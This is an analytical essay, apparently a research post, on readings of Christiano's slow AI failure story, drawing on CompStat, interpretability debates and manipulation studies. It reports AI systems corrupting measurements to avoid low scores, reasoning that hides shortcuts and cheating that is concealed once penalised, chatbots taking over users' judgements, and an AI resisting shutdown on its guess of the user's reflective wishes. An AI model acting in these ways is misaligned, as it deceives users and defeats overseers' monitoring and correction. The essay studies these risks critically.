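Part I of Christiano's post is about understanding reasons and whole industries. Bob's helper has to know why a choice would turn out well. The "incomprehensible system" that works to appear prosperous is an entire economy, which people fail to repair because it has become too complex. Part I does not mention internal computation, but Part II touches on it when Christiano suggests that engineers might avoid end-to-end optimisation (training a whole system at once on its final results). He thinks avoiding it could help people better understand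 and control the reasoning that emerges.

A perfect tool for inspecting neural networks would therefore not be enough to restore what people lose in Part I. It would help if people could use it to discover why a system acts as it does, but it might reveal very little about how a million systems behave together.

### CompStat and the people who knew

Plenty of human institutions are hard to follow too, so the methods reading needs a reason why AI would make things worse. Sam Clarke (2020) gives one in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, a post mainly about whether the slow failure would become permanent. Clarke argues that most human institutions are at least somewhat interpretable, so people who tamper with a measurement are likely to get caught. Machine learning systems are harder to interpret, so their tampering might escape notice.

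Clarke's example is CompStat, a management system the New York police introduced in 1994. Senior officers use up-to-date crime figures to question precinct commanders at regular meetings, and commanders who do badly may lose their posts. Citing a podcast, Clarke writes that in one year reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that it was down only about 40 per cent.

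The numbers probably come from a survey by two criminal justice researchers, where they meant something different. Eterno and Silverman (2012), in *Recent editorial Policing by the Numbers in The New York Times*, describe emailing 4,069 retired officers, of whom 1,962 replied. The police claimed that crime had fallen by about 80 per cent since 1990, a period of some two decades. Sixty per cent of the respondents lacked confidence in that figure. Most of these doubters thought crime had fallen by less, and their average estimate was 42 per cent. The lower number is therefore the average impression of roughly half the respondents, and it excludes everyone who believed the official figure.

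Crime in New York did fall a long way. The Society Pages, a sociology site, quotes a defence of the police figures that relies on crimes that are hard to hide. Killings tend to come to light when somebody finds the body, and they fell from 1,951 in 1993 to 471 in 2009. Car thefts, which drivers need to report to the police to claim on their insurance, fell by 90 per cent. Grand larceny, which officers can easily downgrade by recording a lower value for the stolen goods, fell by only about 55 per cent. If tampering had produced most of the decline, larceny should have fallen the most.

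Officers did tamper with the figures, though. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, asked retirees whether they personally knew of crime reports changed to make the numbers look better.

| Year of retirement | Knew of changed reports |
|---|---|
| 1981–1993, before CompStat | 30.3% |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% |

According to the retirees, supervisors split a robbery into a theft and an assault, which are both lesser crimes, or recorded a burglary as trespassing. One respondent had heard a senior official tell commanders to count several burglaries in an apartment building as one. Another described supervisors rewriting a report after the officer had handed it in and photocopying his signature onto the new version.

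According to HuffPost (2012), a police spokesman objected that the researchers had not explained how they put their sample together. The 2014 paper explains that the sample came from a police database of retirees who had signed up voluntarily, partly so that the department could call on them in emergencies. The researchers argue that such people would be more favourable to the department than most. Still, a survey of memories can show that tampering was common but not how far it distorted the totals.

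Clarke is right that the tampering came out, but it took years. *Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D.*, written on behalf of Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer who sued the city, describes what happened. Two police unions publicly complained in 2004, ten years after CompStat began. Around the same time, the head of a city anti-corruption commission asked to see the written crime reports. He resigned after the police refused and the mayor backed them. In October 2009, Schoolcraft secretly recorded a supervisor telling officers not to take a robbery report if the victim wouldn't go back to see the detectives. Officers later took Schoolcraft by force to a psychiatric hospital, where he spent six days. An internal investigation confirmed nearly all his allegations in June 2010, but the public only learned of this in 2012, when a reporter found the document.

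According to Morganteen (2013), the police commissioner ordered an outside review in early 2011 under pressure from the survey research and the coverage of Schoolcraft's tapes. DNAinfo (2013) reported that the reviewers called the department's auditing "robust" but also listed ways to better control the risk of manipulation. The reviewers examined the auditing system but not the written complaints.

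So the institution was not very open to inspection. The tampering came out mainly because many people had taken part in it or watched it, and they understood what they had seen. They could complain to a union, carry a tape recorder, or answer a survey after they retired. If an AI system learned to distort crime reports by itself, there might be no such people. This possible lack of witnesses is a better argument for the methods reading than the general claim that institutions are interpretable.

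Other evidence didn't depend on anyone's knowledge of the tricks. Emergency rooms in New York recorded 25,181 visits for assault in 1999 and 47,779 in 2006, a rise of 90 per cent, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Hospital visits can rise for other reasons, but a gap that large gives outsiders good grounds for suspicion.

CompStat also provides an example, which Clarke doesn't use, of lost knowledge of methods. Researchers still disagree about why crime in New York fell. Some give nearly all the credit to the police, and to CompStat in particular, while others are much less sure that the police played a large part. People could enjoy the safer streets without settling this, but a mayor who wanted to repeat the success in another city, or to know which police powers she could safely give up, would need to know the answer.

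### The editor and the algorithm

In the comments under Clarke's post, Rohin Shah questioned the premise that AI systems are harder to interpret than what they replace. He thought machine learning systems were "way more interpretable than humans", so replacing individual people with them should not make society much harder to follow. A single system that replaced an entire institution would probably be harder to follow than the institution had been, but Shah guessed that in Part I, AI mostly replaces individuals, at least while people can still prevent the failure.

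A commenter called Ofer replied that Shah must be comparing the numbers inside a neural network with the cells inside a brain, and that this was the wrong comparison. In Ofer's view, it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because people can ask the editor or consult other editors. Ofer concluded that replacing even one person with a machine could make decisions much harder to understand.

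Both had a point, because they were talking about different things. Engineers can copy a neural network, run it a thousand times on slightly different inputs, and record every number inside it. Nobody can do this to an editor, so engineers have much better access to the network's internal computation than anyone has to an editor's. But Ofer was talking about reasons, and people usually learn those by asking.

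They also disagreed about industries. Ofer imagined one AI system advising a chief executive and another advising the regulator, and the two influencing each other, perhaps without a recognisable channel of communication. Shah thought this unlikely because people would probably train AI systems to communicate in ordinary language and behave in vaguely human ways. Ofer answered that such systems would have to compete with others that companies had trained purely for business results, such as the time users spend on a site.

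Clarke conceded that Part I seems closer to machines replacing individuals, but doubted that institutions would then keep their familiar structure. People start at the bottom of an organisation because they have to learn the work and earn trust, whereas an AI chief executive could copy itself to fill the intern's job. If an unfamiliar structure worked better, competition would push firms towards it, and outsiders might find it harder to understand. Shah agreed. His best counterargument was that systems of roughly human ability would still need to divide their work into separate parts, as people do, but he said this argument was not particularly strong.

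Shah's forecast about language has held up well, since today's leading AI systems communicate in ordinary language. Ofer's example has held up too, because feeds and prices still come from systems that nobody can question in ordinary language. Part I supports Ofer more than Shah, since it is about systems that competition selects for measurable results.

### Christiano's talk in February 2023

Christiano later gave lost understanding a smaller role than it has in the methods reading. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Christiano (2023) describes a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most computer code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most trades. The talk's page is dated 26 February 2023, though *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023) lists the event for 27 and 28 February.

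A listener asked why it mattered so much whether people understood this world. Christiano answered that most people already fail to understand most things. He would have no idea what was going on in an Amazon warehouse, for example, but would trust that there was some reason for it. He said it was "not inherently bad that no human understands things and only AIs understand something". Somebody at Amazon can explain the warehouse today, but in his scenario there may be no such person, and people relate to the economy roughly as they do to a living organism, which they can see healing without knowing how.

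Christiano thought the loss mattered because the less people understand about a decision, the more they will train AI systems on outcomes. He compared this to breeding, where the breeder keeps the animals that do well without examining how each one makes its decisions. The loss also makes it harder for people to intervene when something goes wrong, so other AI systems end up doing most of the monitoring, and even the law enforcement.

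As in the 2021 story, a system trained this way can gain by corrupting the measurements. If people catch it after it has disabled a server and give it a low score, it may learn to leave servers alone, or it may learn to make sure that nobody gives such behaviour a low score. Either lesson would prevent another low score, and Christiano did not know which one training would produce.

A company may train on outcomes simply because it is cheap and works well, even when its engineers understand the business perfectly. A lack of understanding also doesn't force anyone to train on outcomes, since researchers have tried rewarding steps that people approve of instead of results. A defender of the methods reading could still argue that the false reports in the story are a late symptom of people losing track of methods, but only if that loss is why people turned to outcome-based training. Christiano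 said that he could remove almost any single element of the talk and some risk would remain.

He also expected AI systems to keep each other in check in the futures that go well. People in those futures don't understand the economy any better, but they have good reason to trust the systems that monitor it, either because people have fixed the problems he described or because the problems turned out not to be real. On this view, people can safely lose track of how the warehouses work as long as they are right about what the monitoring systems are trying to do.

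### How much people can read

A modern chatbot can answer questions about its decisions, so it looks more like Ofer's editor than Facebook's algorithm. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning helps people understand how a model got its answer only if it gives the real reasons.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.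 The team also trained a model in six settings where it could get a high score through a planted shortcut. The model learned to take the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the shortcut in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

Written reasoning can still be very useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model look for cheating in another model's work on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the cheating model often wrote plainly what it was about to do. When the researchers penalised the cheating model for writing this, it learned to leave it out and went on cheating.

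These findings fit Christiano's worry about training on outcomes. A model's written reasoning is most informative while the model isn't rewarded for how that reasoning reads. If a company starts to score the reasoning, it becomes another proxy that training optimizes.

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers could see from the trace that this explanation was wrong, whereas nobody could have checked an editor's explanation in this way. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,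 and even then it captured only a small part of what the network was doing.

Shah was therefore right that people can inspect a model in ways they can't inspect a person, and Ofer was right that this isn't the same as knowing its reasons. Because the experiments all concern one model doing one task, they offer little help with the automated industries in Part I, where someone might understand each system fairly well and still not know what the systems were doing together.

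### Proofs that nobody has to follow

People can sometimes rely on a result without knowing the reasons for it. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a computer language called Lean. Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The core of the checker is a fairly small program that people can examine, and it works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so someone who cannot follow any of the proof can still know that the theorem is true. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system produced Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants had solved.

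She has to be sure that the checker works and that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. DeepMind had people translate the olympiad problems into Lean. If they had made a mistake, AlphaProof might have given a flawless proof of a different statement.

Machine-checked proofs show that people can sometimes rely on what they don't understand. But these proofs require someone to say exactly what counts as success. The police can only do this roughly, because they have to decide what counts as a burglary and then look for burglaries. Bob can't do it at all for his question about Alice, because he couldn't use Lean to describe the kind of society he wants, and he might not be able to describe it in English either.

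## The view that people no longer know what they value

A third reading of the slow-failure story starts from Bob's difficulty in describing the society he wants. On this reading, people might have accurate reports about the world and a fair idea of how their machines work, but still go wrong because they no longer have their own standard for judging what they see.

This could be the worst of the three losses, as the example of the investor who pays for malaria nets shows. If her advisers lie about the nets, one true report is enough to correct her. But if they spend ten years persuading her that a museum with her name on it matters more than children with malaria, and then build the museum, accurate reports of its opening will delight her. Even learning how they persuaded her might not make her fire them, because she now agrees with them. Elections, markets and courts have the same weakness,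 since they depend on somebody being dissatisfied.

Parts of the 2019 post fit this view well. Christiano expects laws to succeed partly through ever more convincing narratives about "what's important". Events can't refute these narratives the way they can refute a false story about where the world is going. He also expects "genuine ambiguity" among educated people about whether things are going well, and he calls some of their arguments legitimate. These people are unsure even though they can see that incomes are rising, whereas people whom the system had simply fooled would be confident and wrong.

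The best evidence for this view is Christiano's statement that "humans thinking and talking about the future they want to create" can now steer society. Most people find out what they want by arguing with friends, trying things and changing their minds. If machines outmatch that kind of thinking, people may lose their way of finding out what they want as well as their means of getting it. But Christiano says only that human reasoning will become weak *compared to* reasoning honed by trial and error, so people might think as well as ever and still lose the ability to steer society.

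### Four conditions that look alike

"Not knowing what you value" can describe four quite different situations, and Bob could be in any of them on election day.

Bob may never have known what he values. He likes low taxes and good schools, but he has never had to decide how much of one he would give up for the other. Or somebody may have changed his values with months of targeted messages, so that he now cares most about crime instead of schools. Or he and his neighbour may disagree even though each knows what he wants. Finally, Bob may know that he wants cheaper housing but wrongly believe that Alice's plan would provide it.

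The passage about Bob in the 2019 post mostly describes the last situation. Bob asks whether a vote for Alice would help create "the kind of society he wants", which assumes that he wants a particular kind. To answer, he needs a forecast, which requires knowledge of results and methods. The post's most prominent example therefore supports the values reading less than it seems to. The contrast between reported life satisfaction and a good life is better evidence, because someone can report her satisfaction accurately without knowing whether her life is good.

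The elites argue partly because they disagree, and people who disagree may each know what they value. But Christiano also writes of "uncertainty", so at least some of these people are undecided.

The text best supports the reading that people's values have changed. Companies manipulate consumers, the police manipulate citizens, and laws come with stories about what is important. But Christiano rarely says whether the manipulation changes what people want or only what they believe. Another reading is that people never knew what they valued. That may already be true of most people, in which case AI can't take the knowledge away from them, but it could prevent them from finding out.

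The last sentence of Part I, in which "our current values" end up as one weak force among many, fits poorly with the view that people no longer know what they value. If people still hold those values at that point, they have lost power but still know what they value. If their descendants want other things, values have changed, but Christiano doesn't say he means this.

### Wei Dai's wider list

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, commented on Christiano's post with five more scenarios in which AI could damage people's values, which he thought the story had left out. Two of them were the propaganda that leaves everyone effectively insane and the private utopias that turn out to be terrible. In another, AI systems gain an advantage by merging, which is easier if each has a precise statement of its goals. That gives people a reason to write their values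 down early and make them permanent. They might also do this to protect themselves from manipulation. The AI systems would then carry out a version of human values that is terrible by the standard of what people really want.

Guarding against one of these dangers increases the other. A person who leaves her values open to change may meet a persuader clever enough to change them, but if she fixes them, she keeps her present mistakes for good.

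Christiano grouped the early fixing of values with the propaganda and the utopias. He placed all three outside intent alignment, although aligned AI might help with them. He treated Wei Dai's other two scenarios as factors that would make his own story worse. In one of these, AI-run companies merge until a single system controls a whole country's production. Wei Dai thought this grouping was backwards, because the merging companies looked to him like a separate problem and the propaganda did not. He also asked what anyone should do differently depending on the category, and Christiano did not answer.

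Christiano's distinction is useful for deciding what engineers should fix. Suppose a political party asks its AI system to win Bob over, and the system does so by exploiting his fears. Intent alignment hasn't failed, because the system is doing what its user wants. If Bob's own AI adviser exploits his fears because its training rewarded his approval, intent alignment has failed. The distinction is of little use for describing what people lose, because Bob's values end up in the same state either way.

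The two returned to the subject in 2021, when they discussed Christiano's longer story. Wei Dai worried that people might lose the ability to reason about philosophy in a way that would eventually reach the truth. Propaganda might unhinge them, or they might come to rely on AI advisers that were extremely convincing but bad at philosophy. They might also ask AI to protect them from unwanted changes in their values when nobody could reliably tell such changes from moral progress. For example, an eighteenth-century slave owner with such an AI might have told it to keep abolitionist pamphlets away from him.

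Christiano thought that a defender could usually match an attacker. Suppose an attacker wants to convert someone to a moral theory. The attacker's AI drafts several natural-sounding messages and sends the one most likely to persuade the target. An equally capable defending AI can also predict that message's effect, and after a few more messages it will notice that they all push the target toward the same theory.

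Wei Dai raised a harder case, an ordinary-looking conversation about ethics in which the errors are philosophical and neither the person nor her AI can detect them. Christiano granted that the defender might then be unable to tell whether someone was steering the conversation or honest argument had led there. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depended on things that other people knew and the defender did not. He compared the problem as a whole to cybersecurity, in that it didn't seem especially hard in principle but might still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

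### Flexible influence

Christiano's main answer to worries about values is that people can settle the hard questions later. That works only if they still have something to decide about when the time comes. His *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) sets out this condition, using the term "flexible influence" for resources and power that people can later turn to whatever goals they settle on. Similarly, a teenager with a trust fund who has no idea what she wants from life suffers little harm from not knowing if the trustees look after the money until she is thirty.

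The assumption's name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one to gain about as much flexible influence.

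Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, had made an argument that needs this assumption. If people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the rest, people could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can compete as well as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much influence over the future as the AI, and people together should keep about 99 per cent of that influence. The groups wouldn't have to spy on the AI to compete this well. Christiano explained to Wei Dai that people's own AI systems would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy.

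If the assumption holds, people can afford not to know what they value. Christiano listed eleven ways in which it could fail, and several of them depend on what the competitors value. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted most of the list in the comments, put three of these together because they favour simple goals:

- It is easier to build AI systems that pursue goals people can check.
- It is easier to build institutions that pursue such goals.
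- It is easier for many parties to coordinate around a simple goal than a complicated one.

The first two are close to Part I of the 2019 post. They imply that someone who wants only to own as much steel as possible will get help more easily than someone who wants a good society but isn't sure what that is. The uncertain person competes at a disadvantage even though she isn't making a mistake.

Other cases arise because people have to stay alive and sane to decide things later. An AI whose goal is to produce steel can pursue it with no humans around, whereas human values may require living people who can say how to spend what they have saved. Those people will also want to stay in touch with the rest of the world, which exposes them to persuasion. If persuasion becomes an important way of gaining power, values that are easy to argue for will spread whether or not they are good. In the last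 case on the list, people have many preferences besides gaining influence for later, so they might spend their resources on a comfortable life while an AI saves everything.

Christiano argued that an AI that cares more about the distant future than people do would get a one-time advantage, after which the competition would go on as before. Wei Dai objected that people might conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the distant future all along, and by then they could have lost much of what the universe had to offer because of that one-time advantage. Christiano replied that he did worry about people failing to understand or care about the long term, and particularly that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

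### Preferences on reflection

Wei Dai's deeper objection was about the AI systems that would gather this influence on people's behalf. Christiano wanted them to be corrigible, which roughly means that they keep their users informed and in control and let people correct them. But users are impatient, misjudge their interests, and can't follow subtle plans. Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects the resulting mistakes will do much worse than one that works out what its user really wants and pursues it with superhuman skill, and worse still if unaligned systems are around to exploit the mistakes. For example, a cautious investor whose AI buys only what she understands will lose to a rival whose AI has no such limit.

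Christiano answered that he meant an AI that follows instructions like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want," not ones like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier essays had described far narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was using a narrow sense of "short-term preferences" to argue that the AI would be safe, and a broad one to argue that it could compete.

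In response, Christiano distinguished a person's preferences as elicited, which are what she says she wants when asked, from her preferences on reflection, which are what she would want after thinking it through. He called this the most important distinction to make clear, and said he had meant the second kind. He argued that a user may be unable to tell whether she is in control of a complicated situation, so her wish to stay in control has to mean control as she would judge it if she understood what was going on, not just the feeling of control. On this view, the AI should help her gather resources that she doesn't yet recognise as useful.

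Christiano named some limits of this idea. A person might become selfish after long reflection and reject what she cares about today, and there may be no process of reflection that gets the right answer. He still thought reflection was the best mechanism anyone could hope to find, since people could build any better way of discovering what they want into the process.

Wei Dai then asked whether an AI might resist when its user tries to turn it off, if it believes she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that engineers might want to make an AI always accept correction, even when its user would on reflection prefer otherwise, because that would be more robust. Wei Dai also noted that the AI would have to learn that its user wants to stay in control, learn how she would want to reflect, and start from an accurate picture of her mind. Christiano agreed that the AI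 would still need to be trying to do the right thing, and that things were most likely to fail because it was not.

An AI that acts on the preferences a user would have on reflection relies on knowing her values better than she does. If it is wrong, she will find it hard to notice. Christiano's proposal reduces this danger because the AI can get into a good position and ask her later, rather than working out her values in full and then optimising for them, which he thought would be much worse. The user then makes the final judgement, which is safe only if her values are still intact by then.

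### Value capture

People's values can change without a propagandist or a clever machine. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. John and Shelley wouldn't come to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners because their Fitbits showed they hadn't reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that step counts mattered more than anything else on the trip.

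Nguyen calls this value capture. *Value Capture* defines it in three stages. First, a person has rich and subtle values, or is developing them. She then enters a social setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. Finally, the simplified version comes to dominate her practical reasoning. Its examples include likes on Twitter, citation rates, school rankings and grade averages. Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable because crisp values have an advantage over vague ones, both in private reasoning and when people justify themselves to others. A professor can defend a hiring decision more easily with a citation count than with her sense that a candidate's work is deep.

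Nguyen doesn't count it as value capture when people use a measure "under full reflective control", choosing it, watching it and adjusting it in light of their richer values. Someone who counts steps for a month because her doctor is worried about her heart, and stops when it no longer helps, hasn't lost anything.

In Christiano's story, a proxy drifts away from what people care about, and for a while they notice and repair it. Value capture adds to this account a case in which people start to care about the proxy itself and so no longer see a gap. If the city council wants less crime, it will order a shorter crime form once it finds out about the thirty-page one its police introduced. But if it has come to want low *reported* crime, it will see nothing to repair. Its members may even feel that they know their goals better, because they can now state them as a number.

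Nguyen's cases show how this can happen, but not how often it does or how hard it is to undo, since John and Shelley could have taken off their Fitbits. Value capture happens without AI, so it is evidence about a weakness that AI might exploit. AI could make value capture worse by scoring parts of life that nobody has scored before, such as how good a friend someone is.

### Feeds that change their users

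Stuart Russell goes further than Nguyen. He argues, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and elsewhere, that algorithms rewarded for clicks make users more extreme, and so more predictable. In his account, the algorithms learn to change people's preferences because this gets more clicks, although nobody designed them to.

This depends on how the algorithm learns. A system that chooses each item only for its chance of getting the next click isn't rewarded for changing the user, though it may change him by accident. A system that learns from a user's behaviour over months can be rewarded for changing him. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell tested this in simulation in 2022. Recommenders trained for long-run engagement shifted the tastes of simulated users, and the team could reduce the effect by estimating the shifts and penalising them. But the simulated users changed their tastes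 by rules the researchers had written, so the result shows that the incentive exists but is little evidence of how easily real people change.

Field experiments give mixed evidence. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change measurably. This is evidence against a large, quick effect, but weaker evidence against a slow one, because three months is short compared with the years many people had already spent with the algorithm, and the feeds of the participants' friends stayed the same.

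In a 2025 study, Piccardi and colleagues changed the content more directly and found a small effect. For ten days before the 2024 election, they reordered the feeds of about 1,250 X users so that posts hostile to the other party appeared more or less often. Users' feelings towards that party moved by about two points on a 100-point scale.

None of these experiments shows that a recommender in actual use has learned the strategy Russell describes. They also measure attitudes and tastes, which can change while deeper values stay the same. For example, someone can start to dislike the other political party because he now believes false things about it. He has then lost some understanding of results rather than of what he values.

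### A week of conversations with Claude

Chatbot conversations offer more direct evidence, because people ask chatbots what is right and what they should do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines three ways a conversation can disempower someone: it can make their beliefs about reality less accurate, lead them to value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or lead them to actions that don't fit those values.

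In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might instead leave her with accurate beliefs about the forest but pressure her into thinking that economic needs should come before nature, when she doesn't really hold that view. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but, short of time, have the chatbot write a public comment and send one that misstates her position.

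The researchers could rarely see a user's real values in a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For values, they looked for users who let the chatbot make moral judgements for them. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. The table combines these results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

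| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. In the cases that concerned values, people most often asked Claude to judge somebody in their lives, or to say whether they had done wrong. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users whom to leave, and users rarely pushed back. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these judgements and voluntarily gave up their own, so they were not passive victims of manipulation.

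This is quite different from the case of the investor and her museum. A woman who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative may know exactly how she wants a partner to treat her and be unsure only about what he is doing and why. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a judgement of character can be one of fact or of value, depending on how closely it relates to goodness.

The empty cell in the table is also hard to interpret. To find cases of actual distortion, the researchers looked for signs such as regret in the same conversation. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". But a person whose values had changed might feel no regret, or might feel it and not return to tell the chatbot. The method is therefore least likely to detect the loss that matters most on the values reading. Sharma and colleagues give a similar warning, comparing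 such changes to how people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before noticing.

They interpret Christiano's story as a loss of both results and values, in which people can no longer see the world accurately or judge it by their own standards. They don't count lost skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered in their sense, so a loss of methods would matter only if it damaged people's understanding of results or values.

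User ratings are closer to Christiano's worry about proxies. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got better ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the people who chose to leave ratings had changed.

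A company that trained a chatbot directly on these ratings would therefore reward it for taking over people's judgements. To test whether a more careful method avoids this, the team had Claude generate 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies, and had Claude write 32 answers to each. They then selected answers using a preference model, a system that scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The answers it scored highest took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random.

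## The view that people understand the problem and cannot act on it

Suppose the city council has regained all the understanding it lost. It knows how many burglaries happened last year, its members can follow the reasons behind every patrol, and after a long debate they agree on the kind of city they want. They want the AI system out of the police department, but they vote to keep it because the department stopped training detectives eight years ago, insurers use its forecasts to set premiums, and the three largest employers will move to the next city if crime rises even for a year.

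Better statistics would not help these councillors. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes risk evaluation from capability restraint. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a line of AI development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer that development, or hold it back when safety requires. A society could be very good at evaluating risks and still be unable to restrain anyone. The people in the slow-failure story may end up in that position.

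### Braking states and millions of optimisers

Christiano gives this reading some support near the end of Part I. The states that "put on the brakes" have presumably noticed something, and they fall behind because their rivals carry on. In his 2021 story, too, no country can safely stop on its own. He writes that "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" will oppose large attempts at repair, and opposing repair is different from hiding the need for it. Many people in the story already have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong".

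But a vague sense that something has gone wrong is much less than understanding. Christiano expects popular reform movements to be badly aimed, which suggests that their members don't know what to reform. When he describes the states that put on the brakes, he adds that the system is optimising for the appearance of prosperity, so part of their rivals' lead may not be real.

Christiano's remark in the comments fits this view better. Carl Shulman wanted him to say plainly that the story ends with machines holding military power that humanity could not overcome. Christiano answered that failure would presumably come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. If so, people are still collectively stronger than the machines when they lose, but they are not united. He worried that emphasizing this would make unity look like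 a solution, when he thought it was only a stopgap.

In a 2019 article for Vox, the journalist Dylan Matthews took the story as a loss of standing more than a loss of knowledge. He wrote that Part I envisions "human irrelevance, as we become agents of machines we created". Shulman complained that the article left out armies. Christiano agreed that Matthews had misunderstood "influence" in Part II as social influence, the kind a company founder needs to win over investors. Control of the military was a central example of what Christiano meant. He thought the article's account of Part I was more accurate, but this is a mild endorsement, since he was only comparing it with an account he thought had problems. People can be irrelevant and still understand what is happening, just as a shareholder with 1 per cent of the votes can read every page of the accounts and still lose every vote.

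### Worse reasoning and outmatched reasoning

Today's best chess players are probably stronger than any in history, partly because they train with computers, but they have no chance against those computers. A grandmaster who loses to one can often work out afterwards exactly where the game turned, but will still lose the next game.

Human reasoning could weaken in the slow-failure story in two ways. People may think less well than they used to, perhaps because machines distract and manipulate them or because they have stopped practising. Or they may think as well as ever and lose to something better. Christiano's phrase "weaker and weaker compared to" describes the second case. Schools, honest news and protection from manipulation help people whose thinking has got worse, but they do little for someone who already understands the situation and is losing anyway.

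The chess comparison fails when the contest is over what people believe. A grandmaster who loses to a computer still understands chess, but someone taken in by a con artist believes something false. In Christiano's ending, human reasoning loses to "manipulation and deception", so people would also lose knowledge in some of the defeats he has in mind. In others they would still understand the problem, as when a legislator knows that a clause will harm her constituents but loses the vote because the other side's AI systems drafted four hundred amendments overnight and found the six colleagues whose support was for sale.

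Rohin Shah expected people to solve even Part I by default. He thought Part I assumed that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, even though people could use AI to improve it. Chess only partly supports his view, since computers have made people better players but still beat them. However, people can unplug a chess computer that they can't beat, so better reasoning might be enough without matching AI's if it helped people agree on rules while they could still enforce them.

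### Clarke's five mechanisms

In the post that used CompStat as an example, Clarke describes five mechanisms that could stop people from reversing the decline.

Collective action problems can stop people from fixing a harm they understand. A police chief, for example, may realise that an algorithm for predicting crime treats black residents unfairly. But the algorithm is cheap, and a chief whose crime figures rise may lose the job, so the department keeps using it. Shah questioned the example because it isn't obvious that people would, on reflection, prefer having only human bias if it meant more crime and higher costs. Clarke accepted this but added that each such choice may entrench the algorithm and set a precedent for using more powerful ones.

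People who profit from AI systems will pay to keep them legal, which is a form of regulatory capture. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators wanted new rules on data and misinformation.

The situation is ambiguous. The measures will rise if AI systems are optimising them, which makes it easier to argue that things are going well. Critics can only appeal to a feeling that the world could be better.

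Clarke illustrates dependence on AI by imagining research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would try to modify the grid and look for flaws in the research, but they would be very unlikely to give up electricity. If AI systems do the work of doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools will close, and then nobody will be able to take the work back.

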